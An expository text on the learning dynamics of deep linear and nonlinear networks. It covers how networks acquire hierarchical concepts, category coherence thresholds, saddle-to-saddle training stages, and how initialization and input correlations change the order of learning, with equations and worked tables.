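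Saxe and colleagues modelled this by adding a new output unit to a partly trained network, for instance one for a newly discovered property of the canary. They trained only the weights from the hidden layer to this unit and kept all the others fixed, so that the new fact would not disturb existing knowledge. If $h_i$ is the hidden activity for the canary and $h_j$ that for another item, the network then predicts that the other item has the property with strength

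$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

The prediction is 1 for the canary itself, and it depends on how similar the hidden activity is for other items. If the network has learned only the living-thing mode, the fact carries over fully to all of them. When it has also learned the animal-or-plant mode, the fact still carries over fully to the salmon, but only at 0.21 to the oak and the rose. At the end of training, the value for the salmon is

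$$\frac{(\sqrt7+\sqrt3)/4-1/2}{(\sqrt7+\sqrt3)/4+1/2} \approx 0.37.$$

Because real stages overlap, the change is more gradual. With a starting strength of 0.001, the prediction depends on when the network learns the new fact:

| Time | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 2τ | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 3τ | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 4τ | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 5τ | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 |

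The narrowing begins only after the network has learned something. If all modes start with the same strength, the four hidden patterns are initially at right angles to one another, so a new fact about the canary doesn't carry over to any other item. In a single-matrix network, it never does, because there is no hidden layer for the items to share. The new fact would change only the weight from the canary's own input unit.

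Carey also found that children merge some concepts as they grow up. Four-year-olds rarely say that plants eat or breathe, while adults attribute such properties to both plants and animals, having merged the two into a single concept of living things. The exact solution cannot reproduce this merging, because items' hidden patterns only move apart while the data stay the same. The squared distance between two items' patterns is a sum over modes, and each term grows with the strength of its mode. Rogers and McClelland attribute the merging partly to facts that children encounter rarely, and partly to new information that they meet later, for example at school. A linear network could perhaps merge concepts if its data changed in this way, but the exact solution assumes fixed data.

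The network learns the living-thing mode in the four-item dataset first, but this is not a counterexample because all four items are alive. The mode represents only what they have in common and does not distinguish living things from anything else.

### When a category is too weak to learn

Some groups of things make better categories than others. Dogs seem to belong together in a way that red things that cannot swim do not. According to an old proposal, good categories contain items that share many features. This can be circular, because one must know which features matter to find the members, and must know the members to find those features.

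A deep linear network finds both at once, because each mode links a group of items to a group of properties. Saxe and colleagues asked how strong a category must be for this to work when most of the data is noise. They considered $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, with a hidden category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ features. Inside the category, an item has a feature with probability $p$, and everywhere else with a lower probability $q$. Success depends on one number, the category coherence:

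$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all, because chance coincidences in random data also produce modes, and a weak category can't be distinguished from them. The result is exact in the limit of very large datasets, and simulations closely followed the predicted curve for several category sizes and noise levels.

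The paper's example has 1,000 items and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, which occurs when, say, $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.1. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of $1600/1265 \approx 1.26$ and passes. A slightly smaller category, with 35 items and 35 features, has a coherence of 0.97 and fails.

Saxe and colleagues conclude that a network can "easily" learn the category of 40, which seems too generous. Their own formula gives a squared overlap of 0.19 between the learned feature pattern and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so the learned pattern is mostly noise. Doubling both the number of items and the number of features in the category raises the squared overlap to 0.77.

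A network with enough hidden units will eventually reproduce every entry in the table, even for items in a category it has not learned. But it has no mode that represents that category, so it has no basis for extending a new fact to the category's members in particular.

### Names for the middle level

The broad-to-fine order seems to conflict with a well-known finding about names. People usually call a robin a bird, rather than an animal or a robin, and they are fastest to confirm that it belongs to this middle category, which psychologists call the basic level. Children also learn basic-level names first. But in the family-tree model, broader distinctions are always learned first.

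One answer is that learning a concept differs from learning its name. Rogers and McClelland counted words in recordings of two mothers talking to their children. Middle-level names were the most common, and of 40 specific names, such as "robin" and "oak", one mother used only three. They then trained the nonlinear network on data in which middle-level names appeared three times as often as the others. It learned to output "bird" before "animal" or "robin", but its hidden activity still separated plants from animals first.

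Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. Saxe and colleagues point out that people often learn the middle level first even in experiments with invented categories, where researchers control how often each name occurs. Rogers and McClelland also found a strong middle-level advantage with equally frequent names, as long as the members of each middle-level group shared many properties with each other and few with other groups.

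Saxe and colleagues propose another explanation, based on negative similarity. If birds and fish tend to have opposite features, their overlap is negative. This strengthens the mode that separates them and weakens the one that separates animals from plants, because the animals no longer have much in common. Take eight items with an overlap of 0.6 within each middle-level group, such as two birds, and an overlap of 0 between animals and plants. The eigenvalues then depend on the overlap between birds and fish, and likewise between trees and flowers:

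| Overlap between middle-level groups | Animal or plant | Bird or fish, tree or flower | Items within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

In the second case, the network learns to separate birds from fish before it separates animals from plants. Calculating the eigenvalues of a regular tree shows that this can happen, but only if a bird has less in common with a fish than with a plant. That may be true of some invented categories, but it is hard to believe of real birds and fish. Frequency and the way people use names are more plausible explanations for everyday names.

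### Distinctions that cut across the tree

Many distinctions do not fit into a single tree. The distinctions between male and female, predator and prey, and arctic and tropical each group animals from different branches. A deep linear network can learn them because the modes of a singular value decomposition need not form a hierarchy. When the network learns each one depends on its strength, as with any other mode.

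Suppose we expand the four-item dataset to eight items, a male and a female of each kind, and add "male" and "female" as properties. The mode strengths become √18 ≈ 4.2 for what all eight items share, √6 ≈ 2.4 for animal or plant, 2 for male or female, and √2 ≈ 1.4 for bird or fish and for tree or flower. The network learns to tell males from females before it learns to tell birds from fish, even though each distinction directly involves only two properties, because sex divides all eight items and the bird-or-fish distinction divides only four.

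In this theory, then, a distinction is "broad", and so learned early, if it accounts for much of the variation in the data. Being high up in a biologist's classification is only one way for a distinction to do that.

### What the word "concept" means here

In this work, a concept is a mode, an axis in the network's hidden activity that links a pattern of items to a pattern of properties. Membership is a matter of degree. Items near either end of the bird-or-fish axis are typical birds or typical fish, and the network responds to them more strongly. This fits the finding that people are quicker to confirm that a sparrow is a bird than that a penguin is. An item's position is a weighted sum of its properties, and the weights come from the data, so no one has to decide in advance which properties make a good bird.

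This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "concept". A mode is usually a contrast between two groups, so the four-item dataset has a mode for birds versus fish but none for birds alone. A person would call the ability to fly a concept, but in this dataset it is spread over three modes.

Modes also depend on the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues added one property, being brightly coloured, to the canary and the rose. The animal-or-plant mode remained, but two new modes replaced the bird-or-fish and tree-or-flower modes. One separated the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, and the other separated the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. The salmon was grouped differently even though its own properties had not changed. The two original modes were especially easy to disrupt because they had equal strength. Any mixture of equally strong modes describes the data equally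 well, so a small change to the data is enough to select a different mixture. Modes with clearly different strengths are more stable.

Saxe and colleagues say their model "barely scratch[es] the surface" of how people use concepts. They list several phenomena that require nonlinear processing and memory: computations that depend on context, working out causes, keeping track of who did what in an event, theory of mind (understanding what others believe and want), and the effects of dementia in a damaged network.

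A nonlinear network can use context to determine which items share a property. Rogers and McClelland taught theirs an invented property of the maple. Late in training, the network extended the property to all plants if it was something the maple can do, but only to other trees if it was a part that the maple has. A linear network that receives the item and the context as separate inputs can only add their effects. Changing the context shifts the prediction by the same amount for every item, so it cannot change which items share the property. The same limitation applies to theory of mind. Anna will look for a ball where it is now if she saw someone move it, and where it was before if she didn't, so the effect of seeing the move depends on the two locations.

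## Saddle-to-saddle learning: why training proceeds in stages

When a deep linear network starts from very small weights, its loss falls in steps. During each flat stretch the weights are close to a saddle, and during each drop the network learns one more mode, or several equally strong ones. The exact solution shows this for specially prepared starting weights. Researchers have since studied whether it also happens from ordinary random weights and in nonlinear networks. They can now describe the whole training path for some simple linear networks, but only parts of it for deep nonlinear ones.

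### From one saddle to the next

A network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 12 on the four living things, and learning the modes removes 7, 3, 1 and 1 of it. If every mode starts at a strength of one trillionth, the S-shaped curves are far enough apart for the error to settle at each level:

| Time | Modes learned | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3τ | none | 12.0 |
| 6.7τ | living thing | 5.0 |
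| 10.5τ | living thing, animal or plant | 2.0 |
| 17τ | all four | less than 0.01 |

At 6.7τ, the weights barely change even though more than 40% of the initial error remains. The network has almost finished learning the living-thing mode, and the weights for the other modes are still too small to change much. The animal-or-plant mode is at 0.7% of its full strength and doubles every 0.2τ, so it reaches half strength about 1.4τ later, and the error drops again. The last two modes are equally strong, so the network learns them at the same time and goes from two modes to four with no plateau at three.

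In the exact solution, all the modes grow from the beginning, each at its own rate, rather than one starting when another finishes. Growth continues even during a plateau. By 3τ, the animal-or-plant mode has grown more than thirty-thousandfold but is still far too weak to affect the error.

### What happens from random weights

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks of any depth that start from small random weights. They did not require the layers to be balanced, and they allowed any smooth loss that is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the matrix the network computes.

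Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, training leaves the saddle at zero along a path on which the network behaves as if it had only one unit in each hidden layer. This path ends at a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one, meaning that only one of its modes has nonzero strength. The theorem requires a single strongest mode at the start, which the four living things have. The result holds with probability 1 for two or three weight matrices. For more than three, the proof guarantees a probability of only one half, because it does not rule out training getting stuck at the first saddle or at others connected to it.

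Jacot and colleagues conjecture the rest of the path. They expect the network to leave the rank-one saddle along a path of rank two, and to continue in this way until it fits the data. They name two obstacles to a proof. One is that training determines how the weights approach the second saddle, and they might approach it from a bad direction, whereas random starting weights almost surely contain some of the component needed to leave the first. A little random noise in the updates would remove this problem. The other applies to networks with more than two matrices, where the loss is extremely flat in every direction at the first saddle but curves upward in some directions at the second, which makes the escape harder to analyse.

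Their simulations support the conjecture. In one, a network with four weight matrices and 100 units per hidden layer went through three plateaus as it learned to fill in a 10 × 10 table of rank three. In another experiment, networks saw only 20% of the entries in a 30 × 30 table of rank one. Networks that started with small weights brought the error on the hidden entries close to zero, while those that started with large weights did no better than guessing zero for every entry. A network that adds one mode at a time can stop at the simplest table that fits, which in this case was the right one.

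Theorists have also described the later steps for some simpler networks. In a diagonal linear network, each input feature has its own chain of weights. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the entire path for two layers in the limit of vanishing starting weights, including which saddles the network visits and when it jumps. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends this to deeper diagonal networks with generic starting directions. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* shows that, in the small-weight limit, the network stays at one saddle until a threshold time and then moves to the next. Each threshold time is inversely proportional to the strength of a mode, as in the exact solution.

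A network's behaviour can also change while its loss stays flat. A classifier's answer is the class with the largest output, however small that output is. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that linear networks with three or more matrices can learn to classify correctly while their outputs are still tiny and the loss has not moved. The rank-one escape that Jacot and colleagues describe comes afterwards and limits the network to at most two different answers, because all the outputs of a rank-one network are multiples of a single pattern. Accuracy can therefore rise, fall and rise again.

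### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026; first released in December 2025) offers a more general account. It starts from the observation that many kinds of layer add up the contributions of similar units. These are hidden units in an ordinary layer, kernels in a convolutional layer and attention heads in a self-attention layer. Convolutional layers are common in image recognition, and their kernels are small filters that the network applies at every position in the image. Self-attention layers are characteristic of transformers, the networks behind language models, and each attention head combines information from different positions in the input.

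Suppose a network with one hidden unit has learned as much as it can about the four living things. It has learned the living-thing mode, and its error is 5. Adding a second unit with all its incoming and outgoing weights at zero does not change the output. The gradient for the new unit's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, so both gradients are zero. The narrow network's best solution is therefore a saddle point of the wider network, where the gradient is zero even though the network could reduce its error by learning a second mode.

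We can also widen the network by replacing a unit with two copies and dividing its outgoing weights between them, say 30% and 70%. The output is again the same, and the copies' gradients are equal or proportional to the original unit's, which are zero. This works for any nonlinear function. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described both constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added two more. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, one unit's incoming weights can be a positive multiple of another's. In a linear network, the new unit's weights can be any mixture of the existing ones. These additions matter because ReLU and linear networks visit such saddles during training.

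Repeating the construction embeds the solutions of a one-unit network in a two-unit network, the solutions of a two-unit network in a three-unit network, and so on. This can be done in several layers at once. In deep linear networks, an embedded solution that does not fit the data as well as possible is always a saddle. In other architectures, it is a saddle under mild conditions, but it can also be a local minimum.

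The paths between these saddles lie on invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. In a ReLU network, units with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear network, any linear dependence between units persists. A network with 100 hidden units that are all multiples of one another can compute only what a one-unit network can, so its effective width is one.

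In one step of saddle-to-saddle learning, the network starts near a saddle with an effective width of one. A small disturbance breaks one of the constraints that tie its units together, putting the network on a manifold with an effective width of two. During training, the network moves along this manifold to the best solution that two units can express. If that solution does not fit the data, it is the next saddle.

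### What "simple" means

On this account, a function is simple for a network if few units are enough to express it. What this means depends on the architecture:

| Network | Early solutions have |
|---|---|
| Linear | low rank |
| ReLU | few kinks (places where the slope changes) |
| Convolutional | few kernels |
| Self-attention | few heads |

This makes the simplicity bias of neural networks, their tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, much more precise. Simplicity in this sense can differ from what people find simple, since a function counts as simple if one attention head can compute it, even if it takes a page to describe. The number of units does not determine which concept the network learns first. In linear networks the mode strengths determine this, but the general framework has no equally simple ranking for every architecture.

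The theorems about embedded solutions and invariant manifolds apply to deep networks and any training data. They show that suitable paths exist, but not that training follows them, since random weights are never exactly on a manifold. Zhang and colleagues argue from two different mechanisms that training stays close to these paths. They call these arguments heuristic and work them out only for two-layer networks.

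### In linear networks, the data separate the modes

Let $p_i$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$ and $q_i$ its outgoing weights, all of which start at random with a typical size of $\varepsilon$. While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so what remains to learn is nearly the whole input-output correlation matrix. The training equations become linear:

$$\tau\frac{dq_i}{dt} = \Sigma^{yx}p_i, \qquad \tau\frac{dp_i}{dt} = (\Sigma^{yx})^Tq_i.$$

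The part of the weights that lies along mode $k$ grows as $\varepsilon e^{s_kt/\tau}$. The strongest mode reaches a size of about 1 at time $(\tau/s_1)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At that moment, the part along the second mode has a size of about

$$\varepsilon\, e^{(s_2/s_1)\ln(1/\varepsilon)} = \varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

If this is close to zero, the weights are nearly rank one, and the network approaches the rank-one saddle closely enough to produce a plateau. How small it is depends heavily on the ratio of the two strengths:

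| Ratio s₂/s₁ | Second mode at ε = 0.001 | Second mode at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 (the four living things) | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

These are orders of magnitude, because the calculation ignores constant factors. Even so, they show why close strengths blur the stages. With a ratio of 0.9, the second mode is already half grown when the network has learned the first. To get it down to 0.03, the starting weights would have to be around $10^{-15}$. (The numbers refer to the size of the weights. A mode's strength is a product of two weights, so it is roughly the square.)

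Near the next saddle, the same argument applies to the correlation matrix without the modes the network has already learned. If several of the remaining modes are equally strong, they grow together and the rank rises by more than one, as in the last step for the four living things.

In this mechanism, every hidden unit aligns with the strongest mode. All the units carry that mode in different amounts, and all of them later carry some of the next one too, so no single unit is reserved for living things.

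### In linear self-attention, chance separates the heads

An attention head has query, key and value weights, and its output depends on the product of all three. Theorists use linear self-attention, a simplified version that leaves out the softmax, the usual nonlinear function. When all the weights are small, each set grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two. The growth rate therefore scales with the square of the weights' size, instead of in direct proportion to it as in exponential growth.

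Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with the simplest equation of this type, $da/dt = a^2$, whose solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1/a(0)-t}.$$

If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second has only reached about 0.009. The initial 10% difference has become hundredfold. If both heads grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

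In a two-layer model with a single output number, when one head has grown to a size of about 1, the others are still of order $\varepsilon$. With one head in use and the rest near zero, the network is again close to an invariant manifold. After a plateau, one of the remaining heads grows in the same way. The resulting weights are sparse, with only a few heads in use. In a linear network, by contrast, all the units are in use but their weights have low rank.

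Which head grows first depends on random differences between the starting weights, but the data still affect how fast a head grows and what it learns.

### Testing the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three modes. The mode strengths followed a power law, $s_n \propto n^{-\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 1$, the second and third modes are 1/2 and 1/3 as strong as the first. With $\kappa = 0$, all three are equally strong.

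| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units or heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| Mode strengths closer together | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| Mode strengths equal | only the first plateau remains | later plateaus remain too |

Adding units to a linear network that already has enough of them does not shorten the plateaus, because the data determine how fast the network learns each mode. Adding heads to a self-attention model makes the largest starting values more likely to be close together, so the second head learns sooner after the first. The test with equal strengths is the most informative because it removes the cause of the separation in linear networks but not in self-attention, and the later plateaus disappeared only in the linear networks. These are small models, but the predictions were specific and could easily have failed.

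The plateaus gradually shortened as the random starting weights got larger. At intermediate weight sizes, the plateaus were hard to see, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A network can therefore learn in an orderly sequence even when its loss curve is smooth.

Another test showed that learning in stages does not strictly require small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large low-rank weights with a small random disturbance, which placed it far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell immediately and reached plateaus only later. When the starting rank exactly matched the rank the task required, the loss fell in one quick exponential drop. The network still learned the same low-rank solution as one that starts from small weights, although researchers often take such a curve as a sign of lazy training,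 in which the internal representations hardly change.

### Why tanh networks are an exception

Saddle-to-saddle learning requires a network to start near an invariant manifold of low effective width and to stay near such a manifold as it escapes each saddle. Two-layer tanh networks can fail the second requirement. A tanh network with small initial weights behaves like a linear one at first, so its weights become nearly rank one. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, and nothing keeps the network close to what a single unit could compute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general. The S-shaped curves that Saxe and colleagues found in tanh networks are compatible with this, since such a network can learn at the same times as a linear one while its activity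 is small.

The exception depends on how the function behaves near zero, not on whether it is smooth. Zhang and colleagues also tried units that multiply their input by its tanh, and those networks did learn from saddle to saddle. This function is quadratic near zero, so one unit outgrows the rest, and the others can stay near zero. Linear networks with only one input or one output also have no stages after the first drop in loss, because a single hidden unit can express the whole solution.

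### How much of the path is proved for nonlinear networks

For two-layer networks, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training as alternating between two steps. During a plateau, inactive units turn towards the direction that would reduce the error fastest. During a drop, the active units adjust to reduce the error as far as possible. This algorithm approximates gradient flow from small weights, and it predicts the order, timing and size of the drops.

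Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse because most earlier proofs relied on smooth functions being approximately linear close to zero. ReLU has a corner there, so it doesn't become linear however small the weights are. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, in the fastest direction for such a network to leave the saddle at zero, the weight matrices get closer to rank one in deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\ell^{1/4}$. This is a weak guarantee for networks of normal depth, because even without the constants in the theorem, the guaranteed factor is only 2 in layer 16.

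They also showed that the first layers need not be close to rank one, using an example of eight points on a circle with alternating labels. For a network with three weight matrices, the best rank-one direction has an escape speed of about 0.41, while a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Wider networks found the faster direction more often. On images of handwritten digits, a six-layer network passed two saddles. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, and a second emerged towards the end of training. That fits the saddle-to-saddle picture, but the theorem covers only the fastest way out of the first saddle. It does not prove that training follows this route or later visits other saddles.

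Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved how long the first escape takes when the units are smooth and have a nonzero slope at zero, as tanh does. They considered networks whose first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$, while the others start at normal size. The escape time is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=1), \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\ \ (r\geq3).$$

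$\Gamma$ measures how strongly the correct output correlates with the inputs. The formula has the same form as for deep linear networks, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the escape time when three layers start small and quadruples it when four do. In tests on standard image datasets, Rawal and DeWeese set one constant using a single experimental condition, then predicted the escape times for other starting sizes and other targets. The predictions closely matched the measured times.

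Their second result shows that one stage can involve several concepts. They trained networks with one output on a target that combined several nonlinear features. During the first escape, the network learned a single linear mixture of the features, in proportions fixed by the data, rather than learning them one after another. With one output, the input-output correlation matrix has a single row and therefore only one mode, so the network cannot separate the features at this point. The theory does not cover how the network later learns the rest of each feature. It also requires some linear correlation between inputs and output. If the features' contributions to this correlation cancel, $\Gamma$ is zero and the formula no longer applies.

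*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) examines training after it leaves the saddle at zero. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Kumar and Haupt had already shown that such a network next approaches another saddle. Their new theorem concerns saddles where the incoming and outgoing weights of some units are all zero. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During that time, the weights of the inactive units stay small but converge in direction, which prepares those units for the next escape.

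In simulations, the networks went on from that escape to another saddle of the same kind, and units that had stayed at zero remained there on the way. Kumar and Haupt turned this pattern into a training method that starts with one unit per layer and repeatedly adds units and retrains. They say that no one has established saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run for deeper networks.

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their list of saddles is complete. If it is, a network on a plateau at a saddle is always computing something a narrower network could compute. They also do not know which layers of a deep network add units at each stage. Transformers have connections that let information skip a layer, so they might become more complex by bringing whole layers into use.

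### Stages, grokking and phase transitions

Staged learning is easy to confuse with grokking because both involve a long wait and then a sudden improvement. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, so its training loss is already low during the wait, and the later improvement is on examples it has not seen. In staged learning, a network on a plateau between two saddles has not yet fitted its training data, and the sudden improvement is a drop in the training loss itself.

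Researchers often call a sudden drop during training a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as some condition passes a critical value, as when water freezes. The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Jacot and colleagues use the term in this stricter sense. They scale the variance of the starting weights as $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width of the hidden layers. A very wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle when $\gamma$ is below 1, and close to a saddle and far from any solution when $\gamma$ is above 1. Because $\gamma$ is fixed before training begins, this transition separates two kinds of training run rather than two stages of one run.

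A stage is a change over time within one training run. If the network's starting weights are nonzero, the change follows a smooth curve, even if it looks steep on a plot. The coherence threshold for noisy categories is closer to a phase transition, because it depends on the dataset rather than on time and becomes exact as the dataset grows. To show that a drop in a loss curve reflects a phase transition, a researcher would have to vary a condition such as the starting scale across many runs and find that the change becomes sharper in larger networks.

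## What can change the predicted order

In the exact solution, a network learns stronger modes first because all modes start at the same small size, the inputs are uncorrelated, and training follows the plain gradient. Real training usually breaks at least one of these conditions. A weaker mode that starts out larger can be learned before a stronger one, large starting weights can make the network learn all the modes at about the same time, and some popular training methods can make it learn the weakest modes first.

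### A head start for a weaker mode

A mode's half-learning time depends on its starting strength as well as its mode strength. Suppose one mode has a strength of 1 and starts at 0.001, while another has a strength of 0.6 and starts at 0.1. The network half-learns the weaker mode first, at 1.34τ, and the stronger one at 3.45τ.

Even a much smaller head start lets the weaker mode come first, as long as it starts above about 0.0094, roughly nine times the starting strength of the other. The required advantage grows as the starting weights shrink. If the stronger mode starts at one millionth, the weaker one has to start at about 150 times that strength. With very small starting weights, modest differences in starting strength therefore don't change the predicted order.

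Earlier training can easily give one distinction a large head start. If a network learning the four living things begins with a strength of 0.02 for "bird or fish" and 0.001 for everything else, it half-learns "bird or fish" at 1.95τ, before "animal or plant" at 2.15τ. Predicting the order then requires knowing the network's history as well as the statistics of its current data.

### What earlier training leaves behind

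This calculation assumes that the weights are still aligned with the modes of the new data. Earlier training usually aligns them differently, so the equations no longer separate into one for each mode. Braun, Dominé and colleagues solved this case in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022) by generalizing Fukumizu's 1998 solution. They follow a single matrix that contains the network's function, $W_2W_1$, and the similarities between the items' hidden patterns, $W_1^TW_1$. Their solution still requires uncorrelated inputs, balanced layers and enough hidden units, but it works for almost any starting direction of the weights.

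Training from small random weights produces the familiar slow steps. Interference between the modes stays close to zero, which is why formulas that ignore it work well. With larger initial weights, the interference can grow for a while before it disappears. With very large ones, learning follows a fast exponential curve instead of steps.

Braun and colleagues trained a network on eight living things arranged in a tree, then gave the same items a new set of features with a similar tree structure, such as a hierarchy of colours. The network learned the new features no faster than one that started from random weights of similar size.

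Correcting a mistake can even take longer than learning from scratch. Suppose that, after training on the four living things, the data change so that the canary swims and the salmon flies. The bird-or-fish mode now has the opposite sign, so its strength in the network has to go from 1 to −1. If the layers are balanced, it obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = -2u(1+u),$$

which takes it only as far as zero. Within 2τ, less than 1% of the old distinction is left, and the network treats both animals as an average animal that half flies and half swims. It has reached a saddle. In simulations, tiny numerical errors eventually push the weights away from it, but the delay can be long. If the squared weights of the two layers differ by one millionth, the network half-learns the corrected distinction after about 15τ, compared with 3.45τ for a new network that starts at 0.001. A single-matrix network has no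 such saddle and relearns without the delay.

The solution also predicts, before training starts, how much of an earlier task a linear network will forget. The final function depends only on the latest task, so the loss on the earlier one depends on how much the two tasks' input-output correlation matrices differ. This prediction failed for tanh and ReLU networks, which typically forgot more.

### Rich and lazy training

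The network's internal representations change substantially in rich training and hardly at all in lazy training. Large starting weights can cause lazy training, because a small relative change in many large weights can be enough to fit the data. A difference in weight size between the layers can also cause it. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues solved the equations for this case in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024).

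They measure the difference by a number $\lambda$, defined by $W_2^TW_2 - W_1W_1^T = \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. (In this section, $\lambda$ no longer stands for the learning rate.) For aligned weights, $\lambda$ is the conserved quantity $a^2-b^2$ with its sign reversed, so the general equation for a mode's strength becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

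When $\lambda$ is very large, the solution from a starting strength close to zero approaches

$$u(t) = s\left(1-e^{-|\lambda|t/\tau}\right).$$

Every mode then reaches half strength at the same time, $\tau\ln2/|\lambda|$. For the four living things, with a starting strength of 0.001, the equation gives these half-times:

| Size of λ | Living thing | Animal or plant | Bird or fish, tree or flower |
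|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49τ | 2.15τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.1 | 0.87τ | 1.21τ | 1.81τ |
| 1 | 0.42τ | 0.50τ | 0.60τ |
| 10 | 0.068τ | 0.069τ | 0.069τ |

The order never reverses in this example, but the gaps shrink until they are too small to matter. At $|\lambda|=10$, the larger layer's weight for the bird-or-fish mode changes by only about 0.5% during training, so almost all the learning happens in the smaller layer.

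Which layer is larger affects how the network extends a new fact about one item to related items. Dominé and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a trained network learns a new property of one item while all the other weights stay fixed. With balanced layers, the property carried over to related items according to the tree. The same happened when the output layer was larger, because the small input layer had still learned the tree. When the input layer was larger, its hidden patterns had not adapted to the tree, and the property did not carry over in this way.

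A network can also start lazy and become rich later. This happens if the number of inputs differs from the number of outputs and the large weights are in the wrong layer for the task. The network first gets as close to the solution as it can without rotating its large weights, and then has to rotate them. The larger $\lambda$ is, the later the rich phase starts. Representations can therefore still change substantially after a smooth start to training.

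Braun and colleagues found another case in which an exponential loss curve does not mean lazy training. When the starting weights were large but balanced, the similarities between hidden-layer patterns ended up the same as in a network that started with small weights and learned in steps. Telling rich from lazy training therefore requires looking at the representations.

These results describe linear networks with two weight matrices. Dominé and colleagues note that in nonlinear networks an imbalance towards the output layer can have the opposite effect and cause rapid rich learning, so we cannot predict from $\lambda$ alone which kind of training a nonlinear network will undergo.

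### Correlated inputs

The exact solution assumes that input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In real data, the input varies much more in some directions than in others. The solution needs only a small change if these directions match the modes' item patterns $v_\alpha$, so that $\Sigma^x = VDV^T$, where $D$ is diagonal. Each mode then has an input variance $d$ as well as a strength $s$.

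With the same aligned weights as before, the factor for what remains to learn becomes

$$\Sigma^{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma^x = U(S-BAD)V^T.$$

Everything inside the brackets is diagonal, so each mode still has its own pair of equations:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-d\,ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-d\,ab).$$

If the layers are balanced, $a^2+b^2=2u$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-du).$$

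The mode settles at $s/d$ instead of $s$. While $u$ is small, it grows at a rate of $2s/\tau$, which does not depend on $d$. The half-time is $(\tau/2s)\ln(s/(du_0)-1)$, so the input variance $d$ affects it only through the logarithm. In a single-matrix network, the equation is $\tau\,dw/dt = s-dw$, and the half-time is $\tau\ln2/d$, whatever $s$ is. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) gives the full curves for both kinds of network.

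For a mode with a strength of 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the half-times are:

| Input variance d | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.15τ | 2.77τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| 4 | 2.76τ | 0.17τ |

A sixteenfold difference in variance changes the half-time sixteenfold with one matrix but only 1.5-fold with two.

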